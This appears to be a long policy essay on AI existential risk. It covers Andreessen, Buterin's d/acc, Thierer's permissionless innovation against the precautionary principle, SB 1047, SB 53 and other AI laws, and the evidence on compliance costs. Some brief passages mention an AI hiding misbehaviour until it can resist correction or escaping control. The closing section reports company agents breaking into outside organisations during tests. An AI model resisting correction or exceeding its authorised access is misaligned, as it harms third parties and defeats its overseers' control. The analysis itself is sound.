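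He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. Blocking a useful product therefore hurts society much more than it hurts the maker, and this is the best economic support he gives for the cost argument. However, the figure covers only gains. The maker of a very harmful product would probably bear only a small part of the harm, and would have too little reason to prevent it.

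In October, Andreessen concedes nothing new about the risk itself. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and promises to explain to people that their fears are unwarranted. He does weigh one harm against a benefit. He says it is "undoubtedly true" that people lose choices when machines decide for them, but he thinks material abundance gives them more freedom than they lose. He could have argued the same way about catastrophe, admitting the harm and weighing it against the benefits. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a sympathetic reply by the economics writer Noah Smith, leaves room for such an argument. Smith thinks technology usually, but not always, makes life better for most people, and that good policy affects whether it does.

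### Effective accelerationism

The first two "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto are the social media accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both belonged to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that was growing quickly in 2023. Its name is a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which much of the concern about AI extinction developed. Buterin, drawing on a summary by "Beff Jezos", describes e/acc as an appreciation of the massive benefits of technological progress and a desire to bring them sooner. Andreessen defines accelerationism in the manifesto as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, to run forever.

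Neither description includes any estimate of how dangerous AI is, so a person could call themselves an accelerationist whether they deny the risk or accept it. Buterin thinks much of e/acc's appeal comes from its message to builders that they are already heroes, whereas the safety movement mostly tells them to stop. He sympathises with e/acc in many contexts and agrees that American drug regulators are far too slow to approve treatments. He is warier of its enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the strongest country will reliably be one of the good ones.

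### Buterin's "My techno-optimism"

Buterin published his answer to Andreessen on 27 November 2023. He accepts much of the argument that delaying technology does harm. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, in which the world wars and the Spanish flu are dips in a much larger rise, and concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful. He makes an exception for AI, which he sees as a new kind of mind that may overtake human beings, rather than a tool like most new technologies. He argues that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to rebuild.

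He gives no probability of his own. He cites a 2022 survey in which, by his account, machine learning researchers on average put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent, about the same as a person's chance of dying from an injury or another non-biological cause. He also reproduces a chart of public figures' estimates, quite a few of them above 25 percent. He describes the danger more mildly, as a speculative hypothesis that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and is "worth worrying at least a little bit" about. But even a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a measure that removed only a fiftieth of the risk would prevent eight million expected deaths.

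Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and discourage those that favour attack, rather than have governments slow everything down. He calls this approach d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralized" or "differential". His examples include better air filtering and faster vaccines against pandemics, secure chips in phones, and tools that help people identify scams. Andreessen also wants defensive AI, but he wants everything else developed at full speed too, while Buterin thinks the market will not choose the right direction unaided.

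Buterin supports this with environmental history. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and the air over London cleared because people acted to clean it. These examples refute the idea that technology repairs its own damage automatically. They are less reassuring about AI, because in each case people had years to see the damage and respond, and they would not get that chance after an extinction. Buterin acknowledges that his defensive programme does not solve the problem of superintelligence, so he suggests that people eventually merge with AI, beginning with devices that link brains to computers.

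Buterin also worries that precaution could concentrate power. In nine polls across three platforms, he asked whether people would rather have one organisation control advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small and presumably drew on his followers, so they don't show what the public thinks. Andreessen opposes regulation, arguing that it will create a cartel. Buterin shares this worry about licensing schemes, but the poll results lead him to ask whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, might be more popular because it would give nobody a monopoly.

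### Degrees of concession

Andreessen Horowitz has continued to promote the position in the June essay. In January 2026 the firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast episode recorded just after the essay came out, with a summary that still calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". The table below sorts this and the other statements by how far each speaker acknowledges the risk of extinction.

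| Concession | Statement | View of the risk | Conclusion about precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Andreessen, June 2023 | A category error, though misuse is real | Build as fast as possible |
| None | Andreessen, October 2023 | Part of a campaign against technology | Any deceleration costs lives |
| None | a16z, January 2026 | Fears are misplaced | Leave AI to open markets |
| For argument's sake | Andreessen, aside on regulation, June 2023 | Safety advocates might be right | Rules would still serve large companies |
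| Small | Melanie Mitchell, 2024 | Extinction is very unlikely | Focusing on it neglects present harms |
| Substantial | Buterin, November 2023 | Cites a survey average of 5 to 10 percent | Favour defensive technology, perhaps ban the most advanced research |
| Substantial | Nick Bostrom, 2026 | Allows for high probabilities of catastrophe | Launching is often still worth it, perhaps after a short pause |

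The Blaze columnist says that AI poses "real risks" but not how large they are, so the remark could belong in either of the last two groups. People who accept a substantial risk can still disagree about policy, as Buterin and Bostrom do. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation, whereas Buterin gives great weight to what would be lost if humanity ended for good and is willing to consider a ban.

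## Permissionless innovation and the case against precaution by default

In his October manifesto, Andreessen also called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". The principle is a family of rules about what to do when people suspect that a technology is harmful but cannot prove it. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for the opposite rule, permissionless innovation, since at least 2014, when he published the first edition of his book on it. Unlike Andreessen, he makes exceptions for catastrophe.

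Permissionless innovation and precaution are both default rules. A default matters most when the chance of harm, the effect of a measure and its cost are all too uncertain to show whether the measure is worth taking. It then determines whether developers must wait for proof of safety or regulators must wait for proof of harm.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't prescribe any particular measure, and governments still have to compare costs with benefits.

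The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened them, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precaution whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious, and wanted the activity's proponent to bear the burden of proof. They also objected that cost-benefit analysis favours new products when the evidence is uncertain.

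Under the Rio rule, an official who thought AI might be catastrophic could require cost-effective audits without first proving the danger. Under the Wingspread rule, a developer would have to show that a model was harmless before releasing it. Nobody knows how to do that for a general-purpose model, because people will use it in ways its developer never tested. Taken literally, the Wingspread rule would ban such models.

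Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply something close to the weak version to AI. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. Principle 15 is about the environment, so other lawyers may not accept extending it to AI. A state that accepted the extension would still have to choose between a reporting duty and a moratorium.

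### Thierer's default and its exceptions

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) reduces the dispute to whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. He argues that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", and that people can deal with any problems later. In his view, anyone who wants a restriction in advance must make a "compelling case" that the invention will do serious harm.

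Thierer's main reason for allowing innovation by default is that people learn by trying things. If fear of worst cases guides policy, he argues, the best cases never happen either, and the public gets fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. His examples include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2013 ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. These examples support the default where harm is modest and officials can step in afterwards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that cites Thierer, claims more broadly that the instinct to legislate more often than not "outruns its justification". Even if that is true of most bills, it is weak evidence about any particular one.

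Thierer argues against the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that society should hold back innovations until their developers can prove that they will not harm anyone, or even existing norms and traditions. But he also says that policymakers should not restrict new technologies in advance without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm", which would also rule out the Rio rule.

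In the second edition he added a section on when precaution makes sense, because readers of the first had asked about this most. He accepts at least a light form of precaution against harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and a table in the book also lists "highly probable". He gives uranium and bazookas as obvious cases. He suggests calling this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle".

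Extinction by AI would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but few people call it immediate, and its probability is in dispute. Thierer doesn't make clear whether a harm has to meet every condition. If it does, his exception leaves out the case that seems to need it most. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people isn't "highly probable", but it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It is also odd to require that an irreversible harm be immediate, since by then a legislature may have no time to act. Nobody can produce clear evidence of actual harm from a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

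Thierer also wants officials to do a cost-benefit analysis in each case. An honest analysis would multiply a harm's low probability by its size, so it might justify a precaution that his list of conditions rules out. He says that such analysis "generally cautions against" regulating in advance, but that is a prediction about the results.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) keeps permissionless innovation as the default for advanced AI. He opposes a proposal to treat AI systems as unlawful until their developers show that they are harmless or obtain approval, though he allows that killer robots and pervasive facial recognition by the police may need precautionary rules. Bostrom objects that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", and Thierer replies that precaution still need not become the default because,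 as Bostrom himself wrote, stopping technology would require inventive activity to cease almost everywhere. But as Thierer goes on to explain, Bostrom wanted "limited curtailments" rather than a halt. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is close to Buterin's position.

Thierer's better reply is that limits on AI would not work. Inspectors can track uranium, but code is intangible and researchers can work at home on ordinary computers. This is a version of the useless-measure claim, and it has some force against a ban on all AI research. It has less force against rules for the most powerful systems, which by his own account depend on "enormous computing capabilities". That much computing takes buildings full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find.

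### Sunstein's objection to the strong version

Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, made the best-known objection to strong precaution in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that most decisions carry risks on every side, so a rule against creating any unproven risk forbids both acting and doing nothing. A government that gives up nuclear power may expose more people to coal smoke, and one that builds reactors may cause an accident. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they focus on only one of the risks.

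The same contradiction arises with AI. An official who must avoid every unproven harm cannot approve a new model, because it might help someone build a weapon, and cannot delay it either, because it might help someone find a treatment. A defender of the Wingspread statement could reply that the burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity", and that waiting is not an activity. That removes the contradiction only by assuming that harm from waiting doesn't count.

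Sunstein's objection does not support a default of permission, however. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will cause deaths has the same fault in reverse, since he counts unproven deaths from delay and ignores unproven deaths from haste. Anyone who accepts the objection has to weigh both, as the Rio rule already requires. Thierer quotes Sunstein's remark that it makes no sense to avert a catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". Supporters of a pause should take that remark seriously, because a reckless rival might use the time, but it is hardly a reason to reject a duty to report incidents.

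Sunstein also defended an anti-catastrophe principle in *Laws of Fear*, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He wanted regulators to consider the cost of precaution when applying it. Thierer's principle has the same name but, judging by the table in his book, requires a high probability. The difference matters for AI because estimates of the risk vary widely.

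### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the positive case for permission in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A rule that allows only what people already know to be safe ("trial without error") also stops them learning how to make things safer. He thought prevention made sense where people could predict a danger and knew how to stop it. Otherwise he preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes a blunter version of the argument, about technologies that were "pretty damn risky" early on and became safer only through trial and error "driven by failures".

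Aviation seems to bear this out. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts the odds of a fatal crash on an American or Canadian flight in 1959 at 1 in 25,000. The odds in the United States and the European Union are now about 1 in 29 million. The paper credits much of the improvement to regulation, while Wildavsky's followers would credit trial and error. Both explanations are probably right, since investigators learned from the crashes and regulators then made every airline apply the lessons.

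This kind of learning works only if people survive the failures, notice them and can trace them to a cause. Plane crashes usually meet these conditions, but only some AI failures do. During the 2023 election in Slovakia, faked audio of a candidate spread widely, and the country could see the harm and respond to it. Opaque credit-scoring software can also do harm that people survive, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the program treated everyone else. Even when people notice a harm, they may not find out who was responsible, because developers and the institutions that use their systems can both blame the algorithm, as Eguiluz and colleagues point out. In cases like these, a disclosure rule would probably make trial and error work better.

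People can learn from an error only if they survive it, so trial and error cannot correct one that causes extinction. Wildavsky saw trial and error as a way to accept small dangers in order to avoid large ones, with many people each making a separate, limited trial. A company that releases one model to hundreds of millions of users is not making a limited trial. And if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, there would be no small failure to learn from.

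Nobody knows whether AI would fail in that way. If progress comes gradually and in separate fields, as LeCun expects, people will see many survivable failures before any fatal one, and Wildavsky's method of trial and error should mostly work. But the argument for trial and error then depends on a forecast of how suddenly the danger would arrive, so it can't be used as evidence for that forecast.

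### The comparison with drug approval

Opponents of precaution often point to the approval of new medicines. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that officials have a reason to delay new drugs too long. An official who approves a harmful drug will read about its victims in the newspapers. If the official delays a good drug, patients will die without knowing that a treatment was on its way, and their families will have nobody to blame.

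The hidden harm from precaution can be large. Suppose a drug would save 5,000 people a year and officials approve it two years late. The delay leads to 10,000 deaths. Thalidomide, a sedative, left about that many babies with severe malformations after their mothers took it during pregnancy. It caused a scandal, and Congress responded in 1962 by requiring rigorous trials of new drugs, but a delay is much less likely to cause a scandal.

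Even Thierer, in an interview with Jared Meyer, gave a new drug as an example of an invention that might do serious harm and so justify an exception to his default of permissionless innovation.

The comparison applies to AI in one respect. If an AI system would have led to a cure and nobody builds it, the patients who die will be just as hard to identify. But the people a precaution saves are also hard to identify, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that didn't happen. The claim about officials fits AI less well. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so official timidity cannot be delaying models now. The department that Sanders and Casar propose might well become too cautious, but a reporting duty would give officials no power to delay anything.

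The possible harms also differ in size. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, and the harm largely stops when doctors stop prescribing it, so an official can accept a few bad approvals in exchange for many good ones. An AI system that escaped control could harm people who had never used it, and its makers might be unable to withdraw it. Officials also have better evidence about a drug's benefits than about an AI system's, because researchers have already given the drug to patients and counted how many recovered.

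Drug trials are a form of trial and error that requires permission. Researchers test a new drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and stop if something goes wrong. The trials produce the small failures that Wildavsky wanted, so requiring permission is less opposed to trial and error than Thierer's question suggests. AI companies could also release models in stages to catch problems while they are small, but a test on a small group would not reveal a danger that appears only when a system is widespread or very capable.

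### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a regulator who wants to weigh both sides has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Eguiluz and colleagues quote, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm a technology does, businesses and institutions depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

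Opponents of regulation can use the first half of the dilemma to argue that early rules may aim at the wrong danger. Supporters can use the second half, which Eguiluz and colleagues illustrate with automated systems in policing and welfare that become hard to remove once an institution relies on them.

Collingridge's response to the problem was to advise people to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, which is close to what economists call option value. His advice applies to rules as well as technologies. A legislature may find an approval agency with a staff and a budget much harder to abolish than a reporting duty, which it can let lapse. His advice also calls for more caution about publishing the files of a very capable model than about selling access to it, because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody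 can recall files that the public has downloaded.

### Could safety work make things worse?

Wildavsky worried that precaution would prevent useful failures. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) goes much further and argues that making AI safer could itself be dangerous. It assumes that AI threatens human existence and asks the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A bystander should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would die later instead of breaking a few bones now.

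The argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI system will fail at some point. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

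It follows that we should not take the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilizing surgical instruments or using aircraft maintenance checklists, because those precautions don't make the instruments or the aircraft much more dangerous.

A numerical example shows why the argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose that without safety work, the first failure is certain and kills 20,000 people. With safety work, any failure would come years later, in a stronger system, and kill two million. The safety work then reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of the later failure below 1 percent, since 1 percent of two million is 20,000.

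Cappelen and colleagues expect optimists to reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt it, because safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and because near-perfect safety takes great precision, whereas destruction requires no such precision. Even if safety kept pace on average, one bad fluctuation could be enough for disaster. They give much the same answer to people who would rather limit the damage from a failure than prevent it. They allow that some measures could do both, like handles on a cliff that make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

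The argument's main weakness is that it counts only the first failure. An early disaster helps only if it makes people stop or change course. In the example above, if developers carried on after the first 20,000 deaths, they would build the stronger system anyway, and two million more people might die. The climber cannot get much higher without chalk, but a company can make its model more powerful by adding chips and data, whatever its safety team does.

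Cappelen and colleagues see this problem. They imagine a terrorist who will destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and they agree that nobody should sacrifice the village just to make the first attack smaller. They reply that the real sequence is less certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself better. This is possible, but then the early disaster would help by prompting the safety measures that the argument tells people to avoid. They also cite no evidence about how governments or companies respond to disasters.

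A narrower worry remains, which is that some safety work may remove small, visible failures without preventing rare, large ones. Cappelen and colleagues add that an AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could bring a dangerous one sooner. This is a reason to scrutinize particular safety techniques, but it doesn't support Thierer's case, because someone who thinks powerful AI is sure to fail has the obvious alternative of not building it. Cappelen and colleagues say the consequences for regulation could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

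### The default in American policy

Since January 2025 the American government has officially leaned towards permission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required companies training the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. Druzin and colleagues thought the order fell far short because, by their account, it dealt only with matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 23 January he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American dominance in AI the aim of policy and required officials to find and undo earlier actions that got in the way. The new order gives no estimate of any risk, and the reporting duty he had already revoked was among the lightest precautions available.

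Vice-President J. D. Vance took the same message to an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that restricting AI now would favour established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He did say that not all safety concerns would be dropped, but he gave no test for which ones would justify a rule. Thierer soon published an article on how Vance had reset the global AI agenda, according to a list of his work on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2022). In March he sent the government R Street's comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan.

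The plan appeared in July 2025, and Eguiluz and colleagues quote its warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The warning reflects the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but omits the second half, that this is also when the technology is easiest to change. The plan does make exceptions similar to Thierer's. It provides for government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, and for screening people who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. These exceptions address misuse, the one fear about AI that Andreessen accepted in 2023.

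In posts in September 2026, Trump called the destruction of humanity by AI a hoax. Thierer's default makes an exception when someone can make a compelling case that a catastrophe is coming, but a president who thinks the danger is invented is unlikely to listen to such a case. The posts make it less likely that his administration would add an exception for loss of control to the Action Plan. They don't contradict the plan's existing exceptions, because someone can dismiss a machine takeover and still worry about a terrorist with a capable model.

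## What AI safety rules cost, claimed and measured

The Trump administration removed federal AI rules on the assumption that they were expensive. Several states have passed AI laws despite what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as active federal opposition, and in 2026 some companies paused parts of their own work. These laws and pauses give some evidence about C, the cost of a measure, but the most prominent predictions of that cost were about a California bill that never became law.

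### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would take on the same duties for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

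The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

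Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's firm, led much of the opposition to SB 1047. Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most start-ups would have to move to other states or countries and that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed". He did not estimate what compliance would cost. He also called the safety concerns behind the bill largely science fiction, combining the cost argument with something close to denial, as Andreessen did. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, predicted in a letter to legislators that the bill would harm innovation and California's economy.

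The claim that the bill would cover start-ups was weak. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that even early-stage companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and cited start-ups that had raised that much from investors. But a start-up that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on computing for one model. Midha also argued that the threshold would soon cover small developers, because better methods would let them match the largest models with far less computing. If so, their models would fall below 10²⁶ operations and the bill would not apply to them.

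Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used to cause the harms the bill listed. As Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" at the time, and legislators later lowered the standard to reasonable care.

Some of the firm's other objections were sound when it made them. The version it criticised had no cost threshold for fine-tuning and required company officers to sign a risk certification under penalty of perjury. The later text has a $10 million threshold and requires a signed statement without the threat of perjury. Unlike those who predicted an exodus, opponents who objected to particular clauses helped make the bill cheaper to comply with.

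Open models were a harder problem. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that others had downloaded. But the duty of reasonable care extended to copies that other people had cheaply modified, which a developer cannot supervise. The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could still publish a model after testing it. That is true, but a cautious company might have decided not to publish its largest models. Start-ups that build on those models would then have lost out, even though the bill placed no duties on these start-ups. Nobody seems to have estimated the size of that loss.

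Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that its thresholds were based on a model's size rather than its danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. Cost was a lesser concern. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His argument is mostly a version of the useless-measure claim, though he conceded a substantial risk.

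### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter law. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and that its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law drops SB 1047's audits, allows 15 days rather than 72 hours to report an incident, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

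New York and Illinois followed. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, and regularly give it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois' law, SB 315, resembles the other two but adds annual independent audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The first audits are due in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

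The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including technical documentation and a published summary of training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the act presumes pose a "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it is not evidence that those duties cost too much.

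| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Heaviest duties fall on | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Every year |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Not required, but proposed |
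| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in mid-2026 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In application since August 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Not required, but developers must test |

These laws are narrower than SB 1047, so they cannot confirm or refute the predictions about it. They do cast some doubt on the idea that companies would escape by moving. The New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer could avoid it only by giving up New York customers, which would probably cost far more than complying. Even if a company did leave a state because of such a law, the state would lose much more than the world would.

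Opponents have better grounds for worrying that light rules lead to heavier ones. New York's law has not yet taken effect, but legislators have already proposed a successor with annual audits and fines of up to $3 million a day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. California does not require audits, but in September 2026 it passed laws to register auditors, and Newsom then ordered work towards placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If a reporting duty makes a later audit requirement more likely, some of the audit's costs and benefits belong to the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later policy,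 and better evidence could also lead legislators to drop a rule.

### Estimates of compliance costs

Most of the cost estimates that opponents cite are for other kinds of rules. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, says that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. The article's examples are laws on hiring software. SB 53 does not apply to hiring software, and its thresholds exclude small businesses.

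The article attributes the 17 percent to "industry estimates", but the same number appears in a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated what the planned AI Act would add to the cost of a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used that study to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applied only to companies that had high-risk systems and did not already meet any of the act's requirements.

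*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) used better-documented benchmarks, California's privacy regulations and the reporting rules under President Biden's executive order, and concluded that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That could well be true of laws that apply to every employer who uses AI, but the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of a law that applies to perhaps a dozen developers. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the estimate. Its later report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

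There seems to be no published measurement of what SB 53 has cost the companies it covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law codifies practices that large companies already claim to follow, so the added cost is probably small. The added protection may be small for the same reason, and supporters cannot credit the law with all the safety those practices bring. The law mainly prevents companies from quietly abandoning them.

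By a rough calculation, such a law would have to achieve little to justify its cost. If compliance takes 50 employees at $500,000 each, it costs a company $25 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion, but 5 percent for one just above the $500 million threshold, so the complaint that rules favour the largest firms has some force even here. Five companies would spend $125 million a year in total. At $10 million per life saved, the law would be worth that if it prevented 13 deaths a year on average, which is equivalent to reducing the annual risk of human extinction by less than two in a billion. The calculation leaves out any models that the law delays or keeps off the market, which is what opponents worry about most.

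### The evidence from privacy law

The best evidence about such indirect costs comes from privacy regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The economists estimated that the GDPR would reduce the benefit to users by about a third in the long run, using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market.

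This is a large effect, and most of it would have been invisible to the public. Many of the apps that vanished had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a fall in new entries also removes some future successes. Almost any app could have European users, however, so it was hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. The loss to users was estimated with a model rather than observed directly, and the estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

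The GDPR also helped large companies at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside firms whose tools they used for tasks such as placing advertisements or counting visitors. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of such firms by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, so a study of only the first month would have exaggerated the harm, but the effect lasted among advertising firms.

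Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that compliance costs can drive out small firms. But the GDPR applied to almost everyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including a hobbyist with one app, while the frontier laws apply to a few very large developers. The GDPR is therefore a much better guide to the effects of the EU's high-risk rules or state laws on hiring software than to those of the frontier laws. The EU has tried to soften its rules with "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that these turn regulation into a competitive advantage, but they support the claim with analogies and expected benefits rather than measurements of entry or investment.

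Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out in its letter that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from Europe. The companies were already responding to regulation, but Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in 2025, about five months after American users got them. That delay was a real loss, but far smaller than the permanent loss that Midha predicted for open-source research.

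### The companies' own pauses in 2026

In 2026 two of the leading developers slowed parts of their work without any law requiring it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

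Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during faulty tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.
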